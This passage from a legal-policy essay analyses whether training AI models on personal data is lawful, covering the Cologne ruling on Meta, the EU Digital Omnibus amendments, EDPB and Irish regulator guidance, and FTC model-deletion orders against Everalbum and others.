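The judges held that, for those other people, the prohibition takes effect only once they ask Meta to remove their data from the post or the training dataset. The judges took this principle from *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. The EU's highest court held there that Article 9 applies to search engines, but that an operator has to check a link to sensitive data only after the person concerned asks. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's favourable analysis, attributes the principle to the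 older *Google/Costeja* ruling, but the judges cited *GC and Others*.

However, the EU's highest court had also held that the prohibition applies even if a company has no interest in the sensitive information. The Cologne judges replied that those rulings concerned personalised advertising and online medicine orders, which they did not consider comparable to AI training. They added that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe. Parliament and the member states knew when they passed the AI Act that developers need huge amounts of data, and the judges believed they would have created an exception if they had thought the GDPR prohibited such training.

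The comparison with search engines is weak on removal, which matters most to the people concerned. A search engine can remove a link whenever somebody asks, but a developer cannot simply remove a sentence from a trained model, as the judges admitted. The argument from the AI Act is also open to doubt. The judges had noted earlier that the Act leaves the GDPR untouched in principle, so the lawmakers' silence may equally mean that they intended no exception. Pesch objects that the GDPR does not allow the use of special category data on the basis of legitimate interests. The judges said that this question might have to go to the EU's highest court in full proceedings, but they could not refer it in urgent proceedings.

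### One dataset from two platforms

The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts very large platforms, called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one main service with personal data from another without the user's consent. Meta wanted to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training dataset. If this counted as combining, Meta would have needed its users' consent, so the DMA was the association's best chance of replacing the opt-out with an opt-in.

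The judges decided that the rule covers only the deliberate linking of data about the same person, because lawmakers were reacting to user profiles that Facebook built across services and the rule refers to a single user who can consent to the combination. They considered the planned dataset a "data silo" that linked nothing to particular users. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that the rule is also meant to stop gatekeepers from exploiting the advantage of holding several large pools of data. That purpose fits Meta's dataset well, whether or not anyone builds profiles from it.

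The judges found support in a European Commission decision of April 2025 on Meta's advertising. Meta had supplied only an excerpt because the decision was still confidential, and the judges wrote that the excerpt did not show whether its definition of combining was exhaustive. Freshfields goes further and presents the decision as distinguishing user-level combinations from the bulk use of data for AI training. Pesch, who wrote after the Commission had published the decision, found nothing in it on the scope of the rule.

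Pesch interviewed two people who attended the hearing, one from the claimant's side and one independent observer. According to them, the parties and judges discussed the DMA for three hours, and the judges called Meta's plan a clear violation. The judges reportedly suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with one platform, and Meta refused. Pesch suspects that pressure not to obstruct a fashionable technology changed the judges' minds overnight. This is unproven, and judges may revise a provisional view, but the account suggests that the association came close to winning on this point.

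### What an objection achieves

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, an objection needs personal reasons and the company can sometimes refuse it. Meta's form appears to have been less restrictive, since the judges wrote that any user with remaining doubts was free to object. Because the GDPR already grants a right to object, Meta could claim credit in the balancing of interests mainly for making objections easy and accepting them before training began.

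Users who objected before 27 May 2025 could keep the posts in their own accounts out of the dataset, while those who objected later could only keep them out of future training. Meta told the judges that it would no longer use such data and that the information would then fade from the model, and the association did not effectively contest this. But fading depends on further training. Meta makes many of its models available to outside developers, and leaving a post out of the next version does not change copies that have already been downloaded.

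People also have to hear of the plan and understand it. Meta informed its users by email and with notices in the apps, and the judges found the explanation easy to follow. They conceded that average users can hardly judge the technical questions behind the choice, but thought that those in doubt could simply object. Pesch recalls that in 2024 the option to object was so hard to find that media outlets published instructions. Even the DPC had required improvements to the form. The judges relied on a Meta product director's statement that the revised version worked apart from the usual errors, and gave little weight to the individual failures the association had collected. According to two sources Pesch cites, the director's statements did not meet the formal requirements for a sworn declaration, although the judges treated them as one.

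The biggest gap concerns other people's posts. Suppose a woman objects, and a friend who has not objected posts a captioned photo of her. Pesch reports that, according to Meta's own information on objections, the company may still train on personal data about her in other people's public posts and captions. Nobody can object for the accounts of institutions such as schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages. A child in a kindergarten's photo is therefore protected only if the kindergarten doesn't post the photo or takes it down. The judges specifically considered children's photos but did not require a remedy.

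### What Jonas could do without an account

Suppose Mina had written about Jonas's epilepsy in a public Facebook post instead of on a forum. Jonas has no account, so he would not have received the email or the in-app notice, and he could not use a form tied to an account. His simplest option would be to ask Mina to delete the post, restrict who can see it or object from her own account. All of these depend on her goodwill, and she may not want to object, because that would keep all her public posts out of the training.

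Jonas could also write to Meta directly, because Article 21 lets anyone whose data a company uses object, even without an account. He would have good reasons to object, since a neighbour published his illness without asking him. Pesch reports that Meta had no process for objections to data in other people's accounts, but Meta would still have a legal duty to deal with his letter. He should give the post's web address, explain that it concerns his health, and ask Meta to remove the sentence from both the post and any training dataset.

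Although the court refused the injunction, under its reasoning that request triggers the prohibition in Article 9. Jonas did not make his illness public, and legitimate interests are not an exception to the prohibition, so Meta would have to remove the sentence from its dataset. If Meta refused, Jonas could complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

In practice he would probably be too late, because he would have had to find Mina's post and hear about Meta's plan before 27 May 2025. Meta might also answer that it can no longer find him in the dataset because it has removed his name. Removing his name would give him some protection, but "my neighbour has epilepsy" could still identify him if other details in Mina's post remained. Meta could in any case find the original post by its address and exclude it from the next round of training, but this would not change the weights of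 the model it had already trained.

### The commissioners, noyb and their opponents

The Hamburg commissioner's position changed several times. In July 2024 his office published a paper arguing that language models do not contain personal data. At the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch, he abandoned this view, expressed serious concerns and announced urgent measures against Meta. According to the judgment, however, he accepted that training can be a legitimate interest and, in principle, that Meta needed the data, but he had doubts about details such as car number plates and credit card numbers. On 27 May he dropped his plan for urgent measures, citing the judgment and the value of a consistent European position.

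Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May and said it was considering a European class action.

The judges answered such criticism in advance by deferring to the regulators. The European authorities had spent months on safeguards with this project in mind, and the judges saw no reason why consumers in Germany should need different ones. The argument is reasonable for an urgent decision, but it relies heavily on the DPC not having intervened yet, even though the DPC was still waiting to see whether the safeguards worked.

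Freshfields argues that many companies put personal data into training sets without letting anyone object, and that a general ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. Pesch partly agrees with the first point and credits Meta with giving users more say than its rivals did. Users of X, for example, mostly learned from a viral post that its owner was training a model on their messages. Pesch disputes that a ban would have such an effect, because a company could first train and test a model purely for research, which the GDPR makes easier, and then show a court how much personal data the model reveals. Such evidence would have helped the Cologne judges, who had to assess the risk of memorisation from general literature and Meta's assurances.

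Pesch's complaint that the court did not understand what Meta was building seems overstated. The judgment never names Llama and describes the project's purpose as building an assistant. But the judges also wrote that the project would produce independently usable models available to everyone, and they counted the unlimited number of users as a risk.

### No full trial so far

The Cologne decision is preliminary. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) ("Using personal data for AI training does not violate the DMA, according to the Cologne court") explains that nobody can appeal it, but that the association could bring main proceedings with full evidence. The association was still considering whether to do so on the day of the ruling, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht erlaubt Nutzung von Facebook-Daten für KI-Training*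 (2025) ("Court allows use of Facebook data for AI training"). It does not appear to have brought main proceedings. Mondaq notes that the ruling does not bind other courts.

On 27 June 2025, a month after Meta started training, a Dutch foundation, SOMI, made another attempt to stop it, this time in Schleswig-Holstein. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that the Higher Regional Court there rejected the application on 12 August for lack of urgency. The judges held that SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. Pesch objects that a claim to stop ongoing training differs from a claim to prevent planned training, and that Meta's account of its plans had kept changing. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. German courts have therefore examined Meta's training only under the reduced standards of urgent proceedings, even though the hardest question,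 about Article 9, needs an answer from the EU's highest court. New EU legislation and regulators' guidance may settle part of that question sooner.

### Measured against the census judgment

The Cologne judges applied European fundamental rights, citing *Right to be forgotten II*, the Federal Constitutional Court's 2019 order on harmonised EU law. The census judgment therefore did not bind them, but it remains a useful standard for judging how much control the opt-out left people over their data.

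The project met some of the 1983 judgment's demands. An independent authority supervised it, Meta told its users about it in advance, and the company removed at least some identifying details before training, which is when the 1983 judges wanted them removed. Between private parties, German constitutional law requires only that people have "substantial influence" over the use of their data. An adult who posted publicly after June 2024, read the email and had six weeks to refuse arguably had that influence, at least over posts in their own account.

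The case for older posts is much weaker. The census judgment ties data to the purpose for which someone collected it, and the Cologne judges found that these users could not have expected AI training. A later notice gives people a chance to refuse, but it cannot change what they believed when they posted in 2012, and the judges treated silence as if it settled the matter. This is close to notice and consent, except that a regulator had examined the terms. German constitutional law might well have required more of Meta, because *Right to be forgotten I*, the other order of the same day, puts platforms of this kind close to the state's position. Requiring consent for posts from before June 2024, with an opt-out for newer ones, would have respected the judges' own finding on expectations, but Meta would have lost much of its older material, since most people would probably not have answered.

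Jonas had no influence, and Meta did not notify him. The judges knew that people in his position could not protect themselves, but relied on the low probability that a model would reproduce a single post. The census judgment rejects this kind of reasoning by holding that no data are insignificant under automatic processing. Meta could have reduced the problem without giving up the project by accepting objections from people without accounts and searching public posts for the names they gave. It would have needed to search before removing the names.

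## The EU's proposed rule on AI and legitimate interests

The GDPR does not mention AI, so the Cologne judges had to infer from the AI Act that EU lawmakers would not have wanted to forbid training on mass data. Six months later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c on AI and legitimate interests to the GDPR. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Lawmakers passed the amendments to the AI Act separately, and these took effect in July 2026. Lawmakers are still negotiating the data protection amendments.

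The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The text (document ST 14756/2026) became public the next day and replaces the Commission's article with an Article 88bis. Neither version is law yet, because the European Parliament must still adopt its own position and then agree on a final text with the Council.

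### An article the Council first rejected

The governments had opposed the article for months. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, their compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it. But Agence Europe adds that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the article in February, provided that lawmakers added safeguards.

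A further compromise in June still left the article out. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favours reform, criticises the Council for moving most of these changes into EDPB guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages of an EU law, which are not binding in the way its articles are. The law firm Noerr reports that the Commission feared the June text would undermine the package's main aims, simplification and legal certainty. A group of eight states led by Germany then asked for more time, and the Council took the vote off its agenda. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech technology association AAVIT, welcomed the delay on behalf of more than 30 industry associations that had signed a joint appeal. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft contained Article 88bis.

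### The two texts compared

Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* and Taylor Wessing summarise the Commission's text. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis for software developers, goes through the Council's text.

| | Commission, Article 88c | Council, Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless other EU or national law requires consent | Companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, without consent |
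| Balancing | The company must show that it needs the data and weigh its interest against the person's | The balancing in Article 6 still applies |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Other safeguards | Data minimisation, transparency, express protection of children | A reference to the GDPR's general duty to take technical and organisational measures |
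| Special category data | A new exception for data that a company cannot feasibly remove | An exception for incidental remnants only, with a duty to delete what the company finds |
| Pseudonymised data | A narrower definition of personal data | The same definition as now, with a new rule for recipients who cannot identify anyone |

Neither article declares AI training lawful. Both mainly settle the first of the three conditions for legitimate interests, the legitimacy of the aim, which was the easiest for Meta to meet in the Cologne case. According to Beck's *Digital Omnibus*, the lawyers Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers concluded that Article 88c essentially confirms existing law and does little for companies.

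The article could still influence the balancing. The Cologne judges had already relied on the aims of the AI Act to give Meta's interest great weight. If the GDPR itself named AI development as a legitimate interest, a company could base the same argument on the law that protects the people whose data it uses. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, predicts this effect in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The unions fear a presumption that AI processing has significant value for society, which would tilt the balance against students and staff in every case.

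The biggest loss for people in the Council's text is on the right to object. The Commission's text would have let anyone object without giving a reason and required the company to comply. The Council's leaves people with Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires personal reasons and sometimes lets the company refuse. That is also less than Meta offered, since its form apparently accepted any user's objection. ETUCE also criticised the September draft for dropping the Commission's wording on minimisation and transparency. This matters less because the GDPR already imposes both duties on every use of personal data, though the Commission had wanted developers to demonstrate specifically that they met them.

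Cornelißen reads the Council's text as letting people object to any AI processing under Article 21, regardless of the legal basis. That would be a modest gain. The right now covers processing based on legitimate interests or public tasks, so a customer cannot use it against a company that trains on customer data to perform a contract. The change would add nothing for scraped text, because developers already rely on legitimate interests there.

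### Sensitive data and pseudonyms

The Council's exception for special category data would settle the most doubtful part of the Cologne judgment. The judges held that the ban on using such data applied to other people's details only once those people asked for removal. The Council would add the exception to the GDPR only for data that end up in a training set incidentally. A company could not collect such data on purpose. It would have to delete any it found or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

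The last part matters most for Jonas. If a developer has scraped Mina's post, his letter would alert the developer to the sentence about his epilepsy, and the developer would have to delete it from the dataset. If the sentence has also left traces in the weights, the developer could say that removing them is impossible and block answers that reveal his epilepsy instead. The GDPR would accept this output filter as a substitute, which would give Jonas an enforceable claim to the filter but reduce the pressure on developers to find a way of changing the weights. If a neighbour had posted about someone's divorce, that person would have no such claim under this exception, because marital trouble is not special category data.

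The rule on pseudonymised data has attracted less attention than Article 88bis but may matter as much. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data would sometimes fall outside the GDPR. The Council kept the existing definition but added an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. The data become personal again if the recipient passes them to somebody who can. Cornelißen advises anyone who buys pseudonymised training data to watch this provision.

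Suppose Mina's forum replaced all names with codes and sold its archive to a developer. If the developer could not identify anyone, it would need no legal basis for training, and Jonas would have no right to object. A court should be slow to accept that people in free text cannot be identified, since "the man at number 12" can identify Jonas without his name. But the developer would be the first to judge whether it can identify people in the text, and people outside the company might not know it had considered this. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice, and much would depend on that guidance.

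### What the regulators require now

Three weeks after the Council's vote, the data protection authorities restated their view of the current law in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). They say a company need not treat legitimate interests as a last resort, but may not choose it automatically because it looks less demanding. The company must carry out and document its assessment before it starts processing the data. It must also tell people which interest it is pursuing, and it cannot rely on legitimate interests if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well.

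The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026* apply this test to private developers that scrape data, hire someone to scrape it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. They do not cover a company's use of its own users' data, so they would not have applied to Meta's plan.

Where the EDPB excuses a developer from notifying people individually, the principle of transparency still applies. Extra measures to make the scraping visible and help people use their rights count in the developer's favour when it weighs its interests against theirs. A developer that publishes a list of scraped sites would therefore strengthen its legal position. Jonas could then look up the forum, though he would first have to suspect that someone had written about him there.

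The EDPB suggests that developers start minimising data before they collect it, by first considering synthetic data, then defining precisely what they want to collect, and filtering out certain kinds of data. They could exclude whole sites that by their nature contain those kinds, such as patient forums. After collection, they could search for data with a recognisable format, replace real data where feasible, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest. To keep the data accurate, the EDPB recommends reliable sources, a timestamp on each item and a check before training. The timestamp would show developers how old a claim is, which would help people whose circumstances have changed since it was posted.

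Developers could also exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. The EDPB presents this as one possible measure, so the draft does not by itself make every refusal binding. However, a developer that ignored a refusal would find it harder to show that it had collected only what it needed. As under the Korean guidelines, only the site's operator can refuse, so Jonas depends on the forum to do it.

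The EDPB consulted on the draft and may change it. Article 88bis would leave most of the draft unchanged, because the article concerns the legal basis, while the duties to inform people and minimise data come from other parts of the GDPR. Lawmakers would also adopt the EDPB's suggestion on sensitive data, which covers "incidental and residual" collection in almost the same terms as the Council does.

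### Private messages read by AI agents

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) addressed AI training on private messages, which, unlike public posts, only the sender and the recipient are meant to see. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. To sort email, for example, it needs access to the user's inbox. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several global technology companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After weeks of talks with the regulator, they committed not to do so. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

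The commitment matters most to people who never used the service. Suppose Jonas emails Mina about his seizure, and Mina later connects an agent to her mailbox. The agent can read his email, although he has no account with the company and no reason to suspect that an agent is involved. The company could not easily ask for his consent, and he could not turn training off himself. Mina could, but her choice would cover his illness as well as her own messages, and she probably would not think of him. The friends and partners whose messages trained Iruda were in the same position, and the Korean commission reached its decision only after Scatter Lab had built the chatbot. In Ireland the companies conceded before training on the messages, so nobody has to remove anything from a model.

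A flat exclusion protects Jonas better than any opt-out because it does not depend on what he knows. The DPC also reminds people that they may opt out of AI training and encourages users to read the companies' policies, but this advice is almost useless to Jonas, though it helps Mina.

The DPC does not name the companies or publish the terms they accepted. The commitments cover only training, so an agent may still read Jonas's email and act on it, and the company may store what the agent has read. Only some companies have promised not to train on health and other special category data, and the DPC is still negotiating. It has warned that it will take further action if necessary, but it has not issued a formal decision that a court could review.

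Article 88bis could weaken the regulator's position. A company that wanted to go back on its promise might argue that EU law now recognises AI development as a legitimate interest and that the statute makes no exception for private messages. The DPC could answer that the balancing test still applies, and that people who write to a friend do not expect a technology company to train on the message. It would also have a strong argument, based on the Council's text, that a developer training on mailboxes could hardly call the sensitive data in them incidental, because mailboxes predictably contain medical results, union business and messages to lovers.

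### noyb's charge of expropriation

noyb, the organisation that had complained about Meta's first plan in 2024, called the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its statement of 23 October 2026, noyb argues that any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. On this account, companies could use everything they have collected over decades with virtually no restrictions, including data on people who were never their customers.

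The claim that such use would automatically be lawful does not match the Council's text as Cornelißen describes it, because companies would still rely on Article 6, which requires the balancing. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), a critical report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, also finds that Article 6 remains the legal basis and that people keep a right to object. In *KI* (2026), its September statement on the leaked draft, noyb first wrote that companies would no longer have to weigh interests case by case, and then that the weighing would favour AI in almost every case. The second claim is a prediction about how courts and regulators would behave, which is much easier to defend and resembles what the teachers' unions fear.

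noyb is right about who would be affected. The article covers people who never dealt with the developer and posts from long ago. But current law already produced that result in Cologne, where the judges let Meta use posts whose authors could not have expected it. noyb also has a point about safeguards. It concedes that the Council added references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which contains the general duty to take technical and organisational measures, and objects that both would apply without them. For ordinary data on the basis of legitimate interests, this is correct. "Virtually no restrictions" nevertheless goes too far, given the duties to delete sensitive data and to keep them out of answers.

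The statement also wrongly claims that Germany supported the decision. Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. But Germany was hardly defending the people whose data are at stake. Its objections included weak protection of trade secrets and the rules on cookie banners. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* ("EU states decide on cookie banners, AI training and more") that Germany had also proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. noyb published German drafting proposals from September that would have cut back people's rights to be informed by AI companies and to have false data corrected.

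Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, examines the wider legislation in *The (ab)use of personal and supposedly anonymised data to train AI models* (October 2026). The Swedish law firm Lawgent, which commissioned the paper, sets out Korff's conclusions in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). Korff argues that the GDPR, as the EU's highest court interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions by AI. Korff considers the AI Act's additional restrictions useful but sees no justification for its exemptions, including those for national security and for commercial testing before a product reaches the market. Korff also criticises Article 10 of the Act, on training data, for relaxing purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people most need them.

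Korff's strongest warning is about the definition of personal data. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's change but says that attempts to revive it continue, and that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection and breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 25a could be such an attempt, since it achieves part of the same result for recipients of pseudonymised data. Korff's objection seems to go further than noyb's, because people would have a weak right against the developer under Article 88bis but have no GDPR rights over data outside the definition.

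### The case for the article

The Commission presents the Omnibus as a way to reduce the cost of complying with overlapping laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. Industry groups value the article mainly for legal certainty. Companies have long based training on legitimate interests, but they have had to defend that choice separately before national authorities and courts, as Meta did in Ireland and Cologne. A rule in the GDPR would give them the same starting point in every member state. But if Sens and Sievers are right that the article confirms existing law, it would add little certainty, because each authority would still have to decide the difficult questions of necessity and balancing.

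Aura Salla, a conservative Finnish member of the European Parliament, makes a broader economic argument. Ströbele Romero reports Salla's view that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Salla would prefer European companies to use European data, but would also like to include the data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least pay for them. Max Schrems of noyb shares Salla's worry but argues that the article mainly helps companies that already hold huge collections of data, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Schrems has the better argument here, because a legal basis gives a small European firm no data that it cannot already obtain, whereas a company with twenty years of user accounts can put it to use immediately.

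Governments also disagreed. Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the GDPR. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, and to anonymise what they used. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR regulates what people do with data, whatever the technology, and that an article on AI would break that principle.

Compliance professionals in at least one sector are also sceptical. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The survey is small. Developers can also already do this lawfully if they pass the balancing test, so respondents may have been objecting to current law as much as to the amendment.

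### Parliament's position

Salla shares responsibility for the file in Parliament with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening fundamental rights would make Europe more competitive. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin trilogue negotiations with the Council and the Commission over a final text.

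The right to object is an obvious subject for that negotiation. The Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right, so Parliament could ask for it without reopening the question of whether companies may train on personal data at all. It would help people who know that a developer holds their data. To help those who do not, such as Jonas, lawmakers would also have to exclude some sources from training altogether, as the Irish regulator did with private messages.

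## Notice and consent in the United States: the Everalbum order and chatbot terms

In Europe a developer needs a legal basis before it trains on Mina's post, though Article 88bis may make one easy to find. In the United States a developer usually needs none, because no general federal statute governs what companies do with personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, mostly holds companies to what they have told their own customers.

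### The code of 1973

The American approach started out more ambitious. In 1972 the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study the harm that computerised records might do, and the committee published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* the next year. Its chair, the computer scientist Willis Ware, wrote in a summary of the same name that the worry was that computers gathered people's files in one place and let others reach them from remote terminals (Ware 1973). The committee found little protection for individuals in existing law. It complained that the Freedom of Information Act "barely nods at the interest of the individual record subject", in a chapter now on the website of the privacy organisation EPIC.

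According to The IT Law Wiki, the committee wanted people to take part in decisions about what went into their records and how others used them. Ten years later, the German census judgment went a little further by letting people, in principle, make such decisions themselves. The committee's Code of Fair Information Practice banned secret systems of personal records. It required that people be able to see and correct their records, and to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Record-keepers had to ensure the data were reliable and guard against misuse. The consent rule would have covered much of today's AI training on customers' data.

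Congress wrote much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. An agency that asks people for personal information must explain its legal authority, whether they have to answer, and how it will use the answers (Creative Computing, 1976). Private companies had no such duty. When they moved onto the web in the 1990s, the FTC encouraged them to publish privacy policies voluntarily. In 2000 it asked Congress for a general privacy law, which Congress has not passed.

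The FTC could enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can allege unfairness even if a company made no promise, but it is hard to argue that losing control over one's data is a substantial injury. Deception is much easier to prove, because the FTC only has to compare a company's words with its conduct.

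Facebook's 2012 settlement followed this pattern. According to a later Justice Department complaint, Facebook let outside apps collect data about the friends of their users, even friends who had never installed the apps. The friends could prevent this only by finding a setting on a page separate from the main privacy settings. The FTC called the practice deceptive. It could act for the friends because they were Facebook users too and Facebook had made promises to them, whereas nobody had made any to Jonas.

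### What Everalbum told its users

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, launched a photo storage app called Ever in 2015, and about 12 million people worldwide installed it. In February 2017 it added a feature named Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them and let users attach names. The company turned the feature on for all mobile app users and gave them no way to turn it off.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, centres on a help article that the company published in July 2018. The article explained that the software turned each face into a "face embedding", a string of numbers, and told users that when face recognition is turned on, "you are letting us know" that this is acceptable. The company had begun showing a pop-up in May that gave users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union a choice. Other users had not agreed to face recognition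 and could not turn it off until April 2019. Of the approximately 300,000 people who made a selection once the company asked them, roughly a quarter turned face recognition off.

Everalbum also misled users about deletion. The company warned users who deactivated an account that they would permanently lose access to their photos, and staff told some who asked that deactivation would permanently delete the photos. About 36,000 users deactivated their accounts from January 2017 on, but the company kept all of their photos and videos until at least October 2019.

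Meanwhile, Everalbum was developing its own face recognition software. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections to make four training sets. It tested and then discarded the software trained on the first two. It submitted software trained on the third to a federal institute for accuracy tests. It used the fourth to build the version that ran in the app and that it sold to businesses, under the name Paravision, for security, access control and payments.

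The company left the photos of users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, where the law was stricter, out of the third set. It worked out where users lived from their IP addresses and did not consider where the people in the pictures lived. If someone in Ohio uploaded a picture of a cousin who lived in Chicago, the cousin's face could still be included.

### The order to destroy the models

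The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously for a settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to destroy the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Within 90 days it had to destroy the embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them, along with any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. It had to confirm each step to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Before training face recognition on its users' data again, it would have to explain the purposes separately from any privacy policy and obtain express consent.

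The remedy went further than the FTC's two charges, which concerned the switch for face recognition and the deletion of photos, not training. Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a law firm's analysis, finds it unusual for conduct outside the charges to play such a large part in a settlement. The company had left deactivated accounts out of its training sets, so the photos covered by the deletion promise had not been used to train the models. The fourth training set contained only photos of users who had switched face recognition on or agreed to it in the pop-up, yet the order still covered the resulting model. One can defend this on the ground that the pop-up asked whether users wanted albums of their friends and did not mention training software for security companies.

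Commissioner Rohit Chopra, in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), welcomed the requirement that Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" but complained that the FTC had let Google and Facebook keep comparable technology in 2019. Rebecca Slaughter, who became acting chair in January 2021, said in a passage quoted by the law firm Weil that violators should give up the algorithms as well as the data.

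The Everalbum order is harsher than anything regulators are known to have required of Scatter Lab in Korea or Meta in Europe. Most requests for removal fail because it is hard to find one person's traces in a model's weights. Deleting the whole model made that search unnecessary, and it also removed whatever the model had learned from people who never used the app.

Everalbum probably lost less than the order's wording suggests. It had closed the app in August 2020, and according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra, Paravision said its latest model used no data from Ever. The company also paid nothing, since the FTC cannot fine a firm for a first violation of Section 5.

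If the help article had accurately said that Everalbum applied face recognition to all photos, that users could not switch it off, and that the company used the results to develop products for other companies, the FTC would have had no basis for the first count. An honest notice about deactivated accounts would have removed the basis for the second. The FTC could have tried to prove unfairness instead, but Perkins Coie notes that the agency avoided that theory here, perhaps because it doubted it could show enough injury. Everalbum might then have kept its models, even though it had treated the faces in exactly the same way.

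An honest notice would not have helped the people in the photos. Everalbum's article told users that by turning the feature on, they confirmed they had "the approval of everyone featured" in their pictures. Hardly anyone asks every wedding guest about face recognition before uploading the photos. The order did not fix this because it requires consent only from the user who supplied the data.

### Model deletion since Everalbum

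Perkins Coie called the deletion of models unprecedented, although the FTC had already demanded it in 2019 of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. The FTC used the remedy again in 2022 against Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health data through a diet app, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. King and colleagues, writing in 2025, found no FTC action against a large developer of language models over privacy. Such a developer would have far more to lose than Everalbum, whose training data came largely from its own users. Destroying a chatbot's model because one source was unlawfully obtained would also destroy everything the model had learned lawfully. A regulator would hesitate to ask for that, and a court would probably consider whether a milder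 remedy would be enough.

The FTC has since become more reluctant in general. On 30 March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave an outside company nearly three million user photos, with location and other data, although its privacy policy promised not to share them in this way. OkCupid placed no restrictions on their use, and its founders had invested in the recipient. The settlement forbids the companies to misrepresent their practices and requires neither payment nor deletion.

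Clarifai received the photos and used them to train face recognition. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, and it had made no promises to OkCupid's users. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai nevertheless certified in April, about twelve years after the transfer, that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress, Lori Trahan, that it had deleted the models trained on them. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

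On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) also quotes him as keeping all options on the table, provided the remedy solves the problem. OkCupid's broken promise was at least as clear as Everalbum's, so the difference in outcome seems to come from the commissioners' views of the remedy.

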